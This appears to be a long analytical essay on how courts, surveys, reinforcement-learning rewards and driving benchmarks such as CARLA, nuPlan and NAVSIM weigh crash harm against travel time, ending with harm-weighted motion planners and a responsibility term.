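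Di and colleagues make a related distinction between two ways of controlling a car or a company. A rule about behaviour, such as stopping at a red light, is easy to write but hard to monitor. A rule about outcomes leaves the method open and requires only measuring the result, so it suits tasks such as merging that nobody can fully specify in advance. Strict liability is an outcome rule for companies, and it gives them the right incentive only if the damages they pay roughly equal the value of the harm.

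### What courts charge for a death

They often pay much less for deaths. Until the nineteenth century, courts in common-law countries awarded nothing to the family of someone killed by another's wrongdoing. *Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2004) describes what replaced that rule in the United States. Most states allow damages to dependants for the support they have lost, or to the dead person's estate for future income minus living expenses. Many also allow damages for the victim's suffering before death and for the family's grief. Only five states at the time (Arkansas, Connecticut, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico) allowed damages for what the dead person lost by dying.

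That missing item makes up most of the $11.26 million. In a state that doesn't compensate for it, damages may be close to zero when a retired person without dependants dies instantly. Juries often award more than the formal rules imply, but the amounts are unpredictable. Among the cases that Posner and Sunstein collected, the award was $1.75 million for an 81-year-old killed in a car accident in Washington, D.C., and $10,000 for a 77-year-old killed in a collision between a train and a car in New York.

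In the 75 largest US counties in 2001, the median court award for a death was $961,000 and the mean was about $3.8 million, while federal agencies valued a statistical life at $5.4 million on average. The mean, about 70% of the agencies' value, matters more to a company that expects many claims. But a few very large awards pull the mean up, and courts and settlements usually reduce large awards after the verdict. Neither figure includes families who never sue.

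Suppose a company priced a death at what it expected to pay in court, and its car faced the earlier choice between scraping a parked vehicle and risking a pedestrian's life. At the full social cost of a death, the car would accept the scrape only if the chance of killing the pedestrian exceeded 0.18%. That threshold would rise to 0.53% at the mean court award and 2.1% at the median. Inflation since 2001 would narrow the gap somewhat. But the calculation assumes that the company always has to pay, and under a rule based on defects it often wouldn't, which would widen the gap.

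Posner and Sunstein conclude that average damages for wrongful death would at least double if courts counted the loss of life itself. Pressman later objected to the same omission in the *Hastings Law Journal*, arguing that families typically cannot recover for the happiness the dead person would have had, so the law does too little to deter activities that kill. The omission is defensible if damages are meant to compensate, because no payment reaches the dead, but it is much harder to defend if they are meant to make companies careful.

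Companies and drivers also cannot pay more than their assets and insurance cover. If a small developer had $5 million in total and courts charged it the full $11.26 million for a death, it would pay at most 44% of that, and a crash that killed four people would cost it no more than a crash that killed one. The largest technology companies could pay any likely award, so this limit matters mainly for start-ups and individual owners.

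Nonfatal injuries also go partly uncompensated. Vickrey cites a study of Michigan accidents in 1958 in which people lost $178.2 million and received, or still expected, $93.6 million from all sources. Victims bore the other 47% themselves. The study is old, but the federal accounts for 2019 suggest the same.

### Awards far above the loss

Some recent awards, however, have been large. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver of a Model S was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

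The jury held Tesla 33% responsible. According to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, about $43 million of the award was compensation and $200 million was punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than cover a loss. The $243 million total is about 17 times the current value of a statistical life (VSL), though it also covers a severe injury. A planner that valued a death at that amount would scrape the parked vehicle to avoid a 1 in 12,000 chance of death.

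An award this large need not be excessive. If a company pays nothing for 16 such deaths and $243 million for the seventeenth, it pays about $14.3 million per death on average, which is close to the VSL. Nobody outside the company can work out the real average, because so many cases end in secret settlements. *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that Tesla avoided another trial in September 2026 by settling a case over a 2023 crash. A Model S on Autopilot had hit a fire engine on a Californian motorway at about 70 mph, killing the car's driver and badly injuring the driver's brother. The terms are confidential, and Tesla had settled a case over a pedestrian's death in June, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解* (凤凰网, 2026). The electric-vehicle news site Electrek puts the claims pending against Tesla at up to $14.5 billion.

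The Miami award may be overturned or reduced on appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the Chamber has asked the court to throw out the verdict and to reject any duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't be punished for a crash for which the jury mainly blamed the driver. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia say that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. If the court won't cancel the award, they want it to limit the punitive part to three times the compensation. Since Tesla's share of the compensation is $43 million, the total would then be about $172 million.

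Florida legislators considered a bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. According to Electrek, the bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

Even if the award stands, it gives engineers little guidance about weights. It came six years after the crash, and the jury heard about Tesla's marketing, including the name Autopilot, as well as its software. The case also concerned a system with a human supervisor, who took most of the blame. In a car with no driver, the company would presumably bear a larger share.

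Regulators can take away a company's permit on top of any damages it owes, as California did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. For a company whose only business is driverless cars, that may be worse than any likely verdict. This threat doesn't depend on what a court thinks a pedestrian's life was worth, but it applies mainly to crashes that attract attention, and a company can't easily use it to put a dollar value on a broken wrist.

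The effect of reputation is harder to judge. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* quotes an analyst who expected the Miami verdict to send shockwaves through the industry, but it calls the damage to Tesla's reputation for safety unclear. Reputation also affects developers through their customers, who have more reason to ask whether a car protects its passengers than whether it protects cyclists.

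### What people want from their own car

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) tested that difference in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints with notes. They ran six online surveys in 2015 with 1,928 people in the United States. Most questions described a car that must either kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

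In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. In the third, participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy a car that protected its passengers at any cost and one that minimised deaths. The median ratings were 50 and 19 out of 100, respectively, but participants still judged the car that minimised deaths to be more moral.

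In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each person is tempted to ride in one that doesn't.

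A law could remove the temptation by requiring every car to minimise deaths, but participants mostly disliked the idea. In the fifth survey, average support for enforcing the sacrifice by law stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when it would save ten lives. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with one. The researchers concluded that regulation might increase deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of cars that crash less often.

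These answers are weak evidence about what people would actually buy. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and do not necessarily represent the country. Hardly any could have ridden in a driverless car in 2015, and the researchers warned that attitudes might change. The surveys also told people for certain who would die, which a car's planning software can seldom predict with certainty.

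In ordinary traffic, protecting a pedestrian seldom endangers the passenger. On the street with parked cars, slowing from 50 to 32 km/h takes less than four cents' worth of time from the people in an average vehicle. Passengers who make the trip every day may resent even that delay, and a company that competes on journey times has a reason to notice. But the delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the one in the surveys, and a rule that required slowing down might meet much less resistance.

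## What do the objectives used in driving research weigh?

Owners, courts and customers give a company reasons to count less than the full social cost of accidents. Academic papers are the best place to see what engineers actually write into an objective, because many print the numbers. Most describe reinforcement learning, in which software drives in a simulator, gains or loses points for what happens, and gradually shifts towards whatever earns more. The points have no unit, so a penalty's size matters only relative to the other points. If speed also earns points, a penalty of 100 for a collision may be smaller than the reward for one second of driving.

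### Turning points into a crash rate

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised a test that makes such numbers readable. It compares the scores of three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. Parking ought to score between the other two. If it does, driving and parking score equally at some probability of crashing, *p*:

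parked = (1 − p) × success + p × crash

p = (success − parked) ÷ (success − crash)

At this crash rate, setting off and staying put score equally under the objective. At lower rates, setting off scores better. People make a similar judgement when they leave the car at home in an ice storm.

Suppose an invented objective gives 2 points per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a collision. On a 5-kilometre trip, success scores 10, parking scores 0 and a crash halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95. The indifference point, where driving and parking have the same expected score, is a crash probability of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. At that rate the car completes 9.5 trips for each crash, or one crash every 50 km.

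In 2019, US vehicles drove roughly 230,000 km for each vehicle damaged in a crash (3.3 trillion miles divided by 23 million vehicles). The invented objective would need a penalty of about 460,000 points to require the same record. With a penalty of only 4, crashing would score 1 and staying parked 0, so the objective would favor setting off even if a crash was certain.

### What the test found in older research

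Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, all published between 2017 and 2020. They could test the objectives from only nine, because collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth. Seven of the nine objectives scored a guaranteed crash above staying parked.

The margins were often very large. By their reading, the car in the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, earned 1 point per metre of progress and lost 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage. Wrecking the car therefore cancelled out 0.02 millimetres of progress. A one-kilometre trip scored 1,003 if it succeeded, 501 if it ended in a crash halfway and 0 if the car never moved. In another paper, the car lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian but earned 600 points a second at 60 km/h.

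The other two objectives scored parking above a certain crash, but neither asked for much:

- A planner for crossing junctions with hidden traffic got 1 point for arriving and lost 10 for a collision. Its indifference point was 16.5%, or about one crash in six crossings.
- A planner for driving through crowds lost 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) points for a collision, with speed in metres per second. Its indifference point was 3.8% on a 40-metre trip, or one crash per kilometre.

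The crowd planner's objective was the strictest of the nine, but even under it, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16-to-17-year-old American would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's rate by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes in that age group by 37, a published estimate of the effect of alcohol. The comparison is rough, partly because simulators also count bumps that nobody would report. But if 60% of human crashes go unreported, as Blincoe and colleagues estimate for damage-only crashes, the factor of 2,000 falls only to about 800. One of the nine objectives was for a racing video game, where taking risks is not a flaw.

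In all nine objectives a completed trip scored more than a crash, so a car gained by avoiding crashes whenever it could still arrive. The small crash penalties therefore don't mean that the trained cars crashed on purpose. A small penalty becomes a problem when the car would lose points by avoiding the crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. If the car loses points for each second it waits, it may eventually score better by ramming the obstacle.

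All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they chose their weights used trial and error, adjusting the numbers until the car drove acceptably. These weights should therefore not be read as anyone's considered view of what a crash is worth.

### Why researchers keep the penalty small

One practical reason to keep crash penalties small is that software crashes constantly when it starts learning to drive. If every crash carries a very large penalty, the software scores best by not driving, so it stays parked and never improves.

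Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but think engineers can avoid it. Engineers can start training with software that already drives fairly well, or they can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Knox and colleagues argue that the definition of good driving shouldn't depend on how well the learner currently drives. Their argument is persuasive in principle, but they left it to later researchers to test whether these methods work.

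Small collision penalties are still in use. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) gave their car one point for each percent of the route it completed. A collision ended the trip and took away 1 point, the same as running a red light. They explain that the penalty has to be small enough that, early in training, it doesn't punish the car for starting to drive. On the test above, a car that crashes halfway scores 49 and a car that stays parked scores 0.

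This design deters crashes mainly by stopping a crashed car from earning the rest of its points. A crash at the start therefore loses 101 points compared with a clean trip, while an equally harmful crash just before the destination loses about 1. The method still drove better than earlier ones, scoring 64 out of 100 on a difficult CARLA test, 42 points more than the best-known earlier system of its kind.

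Gigaflow, a system that learned by driving among copies of itself, did even better. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that it covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which it hit something or left the road. These researchers copied most of Gigaflow's reward, and their version has modest penalties. So a lenient indifference point is poor evidence that a car will crash often, at least in a simulator that gives it the exact position of everything. It is better evidence about choices such as how fast to pass a row of parked cars, where going slower always takes longer and rarely prevents anything.

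### Items left out and items counted twice

Knox and colleagues also warn against leaving things out of the sum. For example, a car whose objective counts progress but not comfort can lurch.

The opposite mistake is to count the same loss twice. An objective might have one penalty for collisions and another for the car's repair costs, both of which cover crash damage to the car. Engineers can't simply delete one, because the collision penalty also covers harm to people and other property, and the repair penalty also discourages driving that wears the car out. The suggested remedy is to split the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to outside objects, and repairs to the car, and then drop the repairs.

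Double counting property damage gives it more weight relative to injury and death. If an objective counts a $3,200 repair twice, the cost of a bump that injures no one doubles, while the cost of a pedestrian's death, $11.26 million, rises by 0.03%.

Some objectives include a penalty for a danger but measure the wrong thing. Sisask and colleagues penalised their car for crossing a line on the map while the light was red. The line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so the car sometimes drove round it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. The manoeuvre is more dangerous than running the light, but it carried no penalty.

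### Objectives from 2025 and 2026

Abouelazm and colleagues found that many objectives gave every collision the same penalty, whether it was a slow bump or a pedestrian struck at speed. This is still common. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) subtracts 500 points per collision, whatever the car hits, and adds 200 for reaching the goal. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) gives a stretch of driving a score of −5 if the car hits anything or strays more than half a metre outside the drivable area.

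A few recent objectives penalize hitting a person and hitting a vehicle differently. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It also subtracts 15 for leaving the road and adds 25 for arriving. If parking scores 0 and the small rewards along the way are ignored, driving scores better on average than parking until the chance of hitting a pedestrian reaches 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5%. Methods of this type usually also limit risk through a separate constraint, so the car may drive more cautiously than the reward alone suggests.

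Sisask and colleagues intend to put their software in a real car in Tartu, Estonia. Their reward has no separate term for hitting a pedestrian, and the real car's perception system doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. At the heaviest weight used in training, a collision at 10 metres per second loses the car 2 points and ends the trip. The car earns 0.25 points at each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart, so the penalty equals the points earned in about 40 seconds of driving.

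The penalties in Tartu and in the older crowd planner both rise with speed, but less steeply than the harm. Based on the injury curves from Monfort and Mueller and the 2019 crash costs, hitting an adult at 50 km/h causes about $2.1 million in expected harm, 3.8 times as much as at 30 km/h. From 30 to 50 km/h, the penalty in Tartu rises by a factor of only 1.3, while the speed-squared penalty in the older crowd planner rises by a factor of 2.8.

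### What benchmarks take away for hitting a pedestrian

Researchers compare planners on shared tests called benchmarks, each with its own scoring rule. That rule often shapes what a car tries to maximise, though it doesn't have to. Jaeger and colleagues designed their reward so that driving that maximised it would also get the best possible score on CARLA's benchmark. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) explain in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that the planner that won a 2023 contest simulated 15 possible trajectories, scored each with a close copy of the contest's rules and picked the highest-scoring one.

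The current CARLA rules appear in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*. A car's score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 + sum of penalties)

Hitting a pedestrian adds 1.0 to the sum, hitting a vehicle 0.70, hitting a fixed object 0.60, running a red light 0.40 and running a stop sign 0.25. Hitting seven pedestrians therefore adds as much to the sum as hitting ten vehicles. A car that completes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, one point more than a car that drives perfectly until it stops for good at 49% of the route.

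The formula also deducts fewer points for each additional pedestrian hit. On a completed route, the first collision lowers the score by 50 points, the second by 17 and the third by 8, which leaves a score of 25. Under the older rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each pedestrian hit halved the score, so hitting three left a score of 12.5.

Slow driving can lower a car's score more than hitting a pedestrian. A car that fails to keep up with nearby traffic can add as much as 0.4 to the sum at each quarter of the route, or 1.6 in all. The maximum presumably applies only to a car that is far too slow, but it would leave that car with 38 points, compared with 50 for the one that hit a pedestrian.

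The 2023 contest used nuPlan, a benchmark that the driverless-car company Motional built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The recordings are split into scenes of up to 15 seconds. Under the rules described by Dauner and colleagues, a scene scores 0 if the car is at fault in hitting a vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist. Hitting an object such as a traffic cone halves the score. A car that stays parked when the human driver drove on gets the same score as one that runs over a pedestrian, because a scene also scores 0 if the car covers less than 20% of the distance the human covered.

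NAVSIM, a newer benchmark that also uses recorded scenes, treats a stationary car more generously. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) gives the formula for its first version:

score = no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

Each item is scored from 0 to 1. A parked car that does nothing else wrong scores 7/12, or 58 out of 100. The second version, as *Latent-WAM* (2026) defines it, adds items such as traffic lights and lane keeping and raises the parked car's score to 11/16, or 69. Researchers were still reporting results on both versions in November 2026.

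The table applies the parked-car test to these rules, in scenes where the human driver moved on.

| Benchmark | Clean run | Parked | Hits a pedestrian and is at fault | Chance of hitting a pedestrian at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA 2.1 | 100 | 0 | 50 if it completes the route | None: driving always scores more |
| nuPlan | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| NAVSIM, first version | 100 | 58 | 0 | 42% |
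| NAVSIM, second version | 100 | 69 | 0 | 31% |

Even under the strictest of these rules, a car that hit someone in three scenes out of ten would be acceptable. This is tolerable in a contest where serious entrants rarely hit anyone, since the rules only have to rank good planners. It is much harder to defend when engineers use the same rules to choose a car's path or to train the car.

The benchmarks also implicitly weigh hitting a person against hitting a thing. For comparison, the last row of the next table gives the full social cost of three collisions: an adult pedestrian struck at 30 km/h, two vehicles damaged with nobody hurt, and one vehicle damaged by a fixed object with nobody hurt.

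| | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Fixed object | Pedestrian ÷ vehicle | Pedestrian ÷ object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA 2.0, points lost | 50 | 40 | 35 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| CARLA 2.1, penalty | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| nuPlan and NAVSIM, points lost | 100 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| Full social cost | $555,000 | $10,502 | $5,251 | 53 | 106 |

The social ratios depend on who gets hurt and how badly. If both drivers in the two-vehicle crash suffer minor injuries, the crash costs about $121,000 and the first ratio falls from 53 to about 5. If one of them dies, the crash costs far more than the pedestrian's injuries. So no fixed ratio between pedestrians and vehicles can be right, and the score would have to depend on how severe the injuries are. Motional's software already calculates the energy of each at-fault collision and sorts the results by whether the car hit a vulnerable road user, a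 vehicle or an object, but the energy doesn't affect the score. The next section describes research planners that do estimate the harm to each person.

### Counting only the crashes that are the car's fault

Both nuPlan and NAVSIM ignore collisions for which the car isn't to blame. Under Motional's rules, the car is at fault if it hits something stationary, hits a moving road user with its front bumper, or collides side-on while straddling lanes. It isn't at fault if it is standing still, if someone hits it from behind, or if someone hits its side while it keeps to its lane.

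There is a good reason for this in a benchmark, where most of the other road users are recordings that can't react. If the simulated car slows down where the human driver didn't, the recorded car behind may drive straight through it, and it would be unreasonable to penalise the planner for that.

The same rule is harder to justify for a car on a real road, where a crash can seriously injure the person behind. Suppose a plastic bag blows across the road and the planner can brake hard or drive over it. If braking carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a rear-end collision that moderately injures the driver behind, its expected social cost is about $47, which is a good reason to drive over the bag. An objective that counts only at-fault crashes puts that cost at zero, so even a small expected cost of driving over the bag justifies braking.

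Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, uses a similar case to argue against blame as a measure of safety. A robotaxi that brakes more sharply than people expect could have twice the crash rate of human drivers without ever being at fault. Koopman also describes a real robotaxi that turned left across the path of a speeding car, in a crash that injured one person in each vehicle. The company said the other driver was mostly to blame, though the turn was still a mistake. Koopman warns that machine learning may get good at avoiding blame without reducing harm, as one would expect if the objective counts only blame.

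Supporters of blame-based measures reply that a company shouldn't suffer for crashes it didn't cause. They add that if every car were a robotaxi and none was ever at fault, there might be far fewer crashes. Koopman would keep a blame-based measure alongside one that counts every crash. But counting every crash seems clearly better for an objective, because its purpose is to choose the least harmful action, not to divide up responsibility afterwards. Vickrey made much the same distinction for courts in 1968.

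The best-known attempt to build responsibility into a car's software is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, published in 2017. Its starting point is that no car can rule out every crash. A car boxed in on a motorway can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, and turns rules such as keeping a safe distance into formulas. The minimum gap behind another car is

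gap = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ 2b₁ − v₂² ÷ 2b₂

where *v₁* and *v₂* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *t* is the rear car's response time, *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time, *b₁* is the least it will then brake and *b₂* is the most the front car might brake. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a half-second response, and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for *a*, *b₁* and *b₂*, the gap is 40 metres. If the front car could brake at no more than 6, it would be 32 metres.

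RSS has no weights, but it contains a value judgement. Setting 6 m/s² as the reasonable limit for the front car's braking means accepting the crashes that follow when a driver brakes harder. The formula also has no term for the severity of injuries.

RSS takes more account of other people's mistakes than the benchmarks do. One of its rules requires the car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another. But when a collision is unavoidable, the rules don't rank one victim's injuries against another's. Abouelazm and colleagues describe RSS as a layer on top of the planner. It can block a dangerous action, but the planner still uses its own objective to choose among the actions RSS allows. They knew of no leading reinforcement-learning system that included RSS in its reward.

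### Weights that nobody wrote down

Many planners learn by copying human drivers, and their objectives may not include crashes. The learned planners that Dauner and colleagues trained for comparison mostly minimised the distance between the path they proposed and the path the human took. Such an objective gives a path one metre closer to a cyclist than the human's the same penalty as a path one metre farther away.

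Any concern for the cyclist has to come from the recordings. If the drivers gave cyclists plenty of room, the copy will too, provided it learns that the cyclist was the reason, which it may not. Dauner and colleagues built a simple planner whose only inputs were the car's own recent motion and the centre line of its route. It matched the human paths better than any of the planners they compared it with, even though it had no information about other road users. Following the lane is a good prediction of what a person will do on most of the road, and the objective gives no extra weight to the few moments when a pedestrian matters.

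Recordings also contain very few crashes to learn from. At an average of 25 mph, US drivers travel about 5,700 hours for each vehicle damaged in a crash and millions of hours for each death. The 1,300 hours in nuPlan would probably include no crash.

One can still infer how much weight human drivers give to harm from their choices, as economists infer the value of a statistical life from wages. In the earlier example of a street with parked cars, a driver who passes at 50 km/h instead of 32 saves 3.8 cents' worth of time and adds 18.5 cents of expected harm. That choice makes sense only if the driver gives the harm about a fifth of its full weight or less, or believes that people step out about a fifth as often as they actually do. A recording of the drive would look the same in either case, so software that copies the driver would adopt the speed without the reason for it.

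Some researchers try to recover the weights explicitly through inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the objective under which the recorded driving would score well. Knox and colleagues point out that someone usually still has to choose which items the objective weighs, and that nobody can check the result without already knowing the right answer. The parked-car test can at least expose a bad objective.

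Human driving sets the standard in benchmarks as well. nuPlan measures a planner's progress against that of the recorded driver. Dauner and colleagues note that the recorded drivers often broke the speed limit, so a planner that obeys the limit loses points for being slow. In the second version of NAVSIM, according to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), a planner gets full marks on any item where the human's path failed. This is sensible when the human crossed a line to get round a parked van, but it also means that the benchmark can't reward a planner for doing better than the human on that item.

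### How much developers disclose

Even academic papers often leave out what a reader needs to work out an indifference point. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward, the length of its time steps, the events that ended a trip and how it discounted later rewards. Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for the details missing from the other nine.

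Motional and Mobileye have published useful material, but it doesn't show what their own planners weigh. Motional uses the nuPlan rules to score other people's planners, and its own cars may choose paths differently. RSS defines which actions Mobileye considers dangerous, but not how a planner should trade a passenger's time against a pedestrian's risk among the actions that remain. Outsiders could learn something about that trade from a car's behaviour, for instance by measuring how much it slows beside parked cars when nobody is in sight. But a car may drive fast because its planner gives injuries a low weight or because it assigns a low probability to someone stepping out, and outsiders would struggle to tell which, as they do with human drivers.

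## How can a motion planner count harm to everyone on the road?

For each path the car might take, a planner can estimate how likely the car is to hit each person and how badly the collision would hurt them. These estimates replace a fixed penalty for a collision. Research groups in Munich, Eindhoven and Dresden have built planners that do this in simulation. They calculate the risks in broadly similar ways but combine them differently. Because the planners calculate a separate risk for each person, someone has to decide whether it matters who bears the risk.

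### From a path to a risk for each person

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the method that the other two groups build on or argue with. Ten times a second, their planner generates a set of possible paths for the next two seconds, each with its own speed and sideways shift. A neural network predicts where every road user the car has detected will be at each tenth of a second. Each prediction is a bell-shaped cloud of probability around the likeliest position, and the cloud is wider when the movement is harder to predict. The chance of a collision at a given moment is the part of the cloud that falls inside the space the car would occupy. The planner then calculates

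risk = probability of collision × harm

The harm estimate starts from the sudden change of speed that a collision causes. When A and B collide, A's speed changes by

Δv_A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which they come together. In a head-on collision it is the sum of their speeds, and when one runs into the back of the other it is the difference.

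Suppose a 2,000 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits an 80 kg pedestrian who is standing still:

- change in the pedestrian's speed: 2,000 ÷ 2,080 × 50 = 48.1 km/h
- change in the car's speed: 80 ÷ 2,080 × 50 = 1.9 km/h

The pedestrian's change in speed is 25 times the car's, and this ratio doesn't include the protection from the car's seat belts and crumple zones. If the same car hits a stationary 20,000 kg lorry at 50 km/h, the car's speed changes by about 45 km/h and the lorry's by about 5 km/h.

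An S-shaped curve, like the ones used earlier for the street with parked cars, converts the change of speed into a harm score from 0 to 1:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Harm is measured as the probability that the person's worst injury is serious, severe, critical or fatal. Crash researchers call this MAIS3+, a maximum score of at least 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the *c* values from US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. The value of *c_area* depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Impacts on the driver's side looked worse in the records than those on the other side, but only because the passenger seat is often empty, so the researchers treated the two sides as equal.

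For an adult pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, the curve from Monfort and Mueller gives a 52% risk of a serious or worse injury, so the harm would be about 0.52. If a path has a 1 in 1,000 chance of that collision, the pedestrian's risk is 0.00052. The chances of hitting the same person at successive moments overlap, so the planner uses the highest value of probability times harm along the path rather than the sum.

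All this more than doubles the computing time for each path, from 1.1 to 2.7 milliseconds on one core of a laptop processor, according to *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that develops the planner further. Weighing the calculated risks against each other accounts for almost none of the increase.

### What the harm score leaves out

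Geisslinger and colleagues left property damage out of the score because they think personal injury must always take priority. Property damage accounts for only about 8% of the full social cost of US crashes. They also left out age, gender and other personal characteristics, to follow ethics committees' recommendations.

A more serious problem is that the harm score treats every injury from serious upwards, including death, as equally bad. The researchers explicitly decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But the chance of death rises much faster with speed than the chance of a serious injury. Raising the impact speed from 50 to 68 km/h makes a pedestrian's death five times as likely but raises the harm score by only about 60%, from 0.52 to 0.84. In the US accounts, a death costs 5.5 times as much as a serious injury. A planner that uses this harm score therefore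 gives too little weight to avoiding the fastest impacts.

The harm score has no separate weight for minor and moderate injuries, which make up about a third of the full social cost. An engineer could fix both problems by replacing the score with an expected cost in dollars, as in the parked-car example, without changing the rest of the method.

The model also predicts some harm even when nobody's speed changes, because its S-shaped curve never reaches zero. Geisslinger considers this unimportant because two stationary objects don't collide. But a car barely changes speed when it hits a pedestrian, so the model gives the car's passengers a small risk of serious injury when their real risk is close to zero.

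The car also cannot detect how many people are in another vehicle. Each vehicle gets one harm score, so a full bus counts as much as an empty one of the same weight.

### Four ways of weighing the risks

An objective based on social cost would minimise total risk, which Geisslinger and colleagues think can be unfair. For example, an automated car driving between a lorry and a cyclist could move towards the cyclist to protect its passengers from the lorry, or towards the lorry to protect the cyclist. The path with the lowest total risk could put nearly all of that risk on either the passengers or the cyclist.

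They therefore combine four terms, which the dissertation writes as

risk score = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B ÷ n) × J_R

- J_B, for total risk, adds up everyone's risk and divides by *n*, the number of risks.
- J_E, for equality, is the average difference between any two of those risks.
- J_M, for the worst harm, is the highest harm score on the path, however unlikely that collision is. The planner raises it to a power so that it doesn't swamp the other terms.
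- J_R, for responsibility, adds up each person's risk multiplied by *r*, that person's share of responsibility for the danger.

The *w*s are weights, and the planner looks for a low score. The dissertation uses three invented choices, each involving two people, to show why none of the first three terms is enough by itself:

| Option A | Option B | Lower total risk | More equal | Lower worst harm |
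|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other no risk | Each has a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | A (0.5 against 0.6) | B | B |
| Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other no risk | B | A | B |
| One is certain to suffer harm 0.6, the other 0.5 | Each has a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | B (1.0 against 1.1) | B | A |

In the first row, the option with the lower total puts all the risk on one person. In the second row, injuring both people as badly as possible scores better on the equality term than a small chance of slightly injuring one. This is a serious defect because a planner can always make risks more equal by raising the lower one, which helps nobody.

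There is still a good argument for caring how risk is spread. Small unfairnesses between similar cars should roughly even out over many trips, but they don't for someone who always cycles, because that person is the fragile party in every encounter with a car and gains nothing from the car's journey.

Dividing the total by *n* also changes how much risk counts against travel time, although within one scene it doesn't change which path has the lowest total risk. The dissertation counts two risks for each encounter, one to the other road user and one to the car. Suppose one pedestrian is in danger and the car then detects nine more people standing safely on the pavement. The average falls to a tenth, so the pedestrian's danger has a tenth of its former influence on speed. The plain sum used in the full social cost wouldn't change.

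### Should a careless person's injuries count for less?

The responsibility term reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person helped to cause it. Combining it with the total gives

(w_B ÷ n) × sum of (1 − r) × risk

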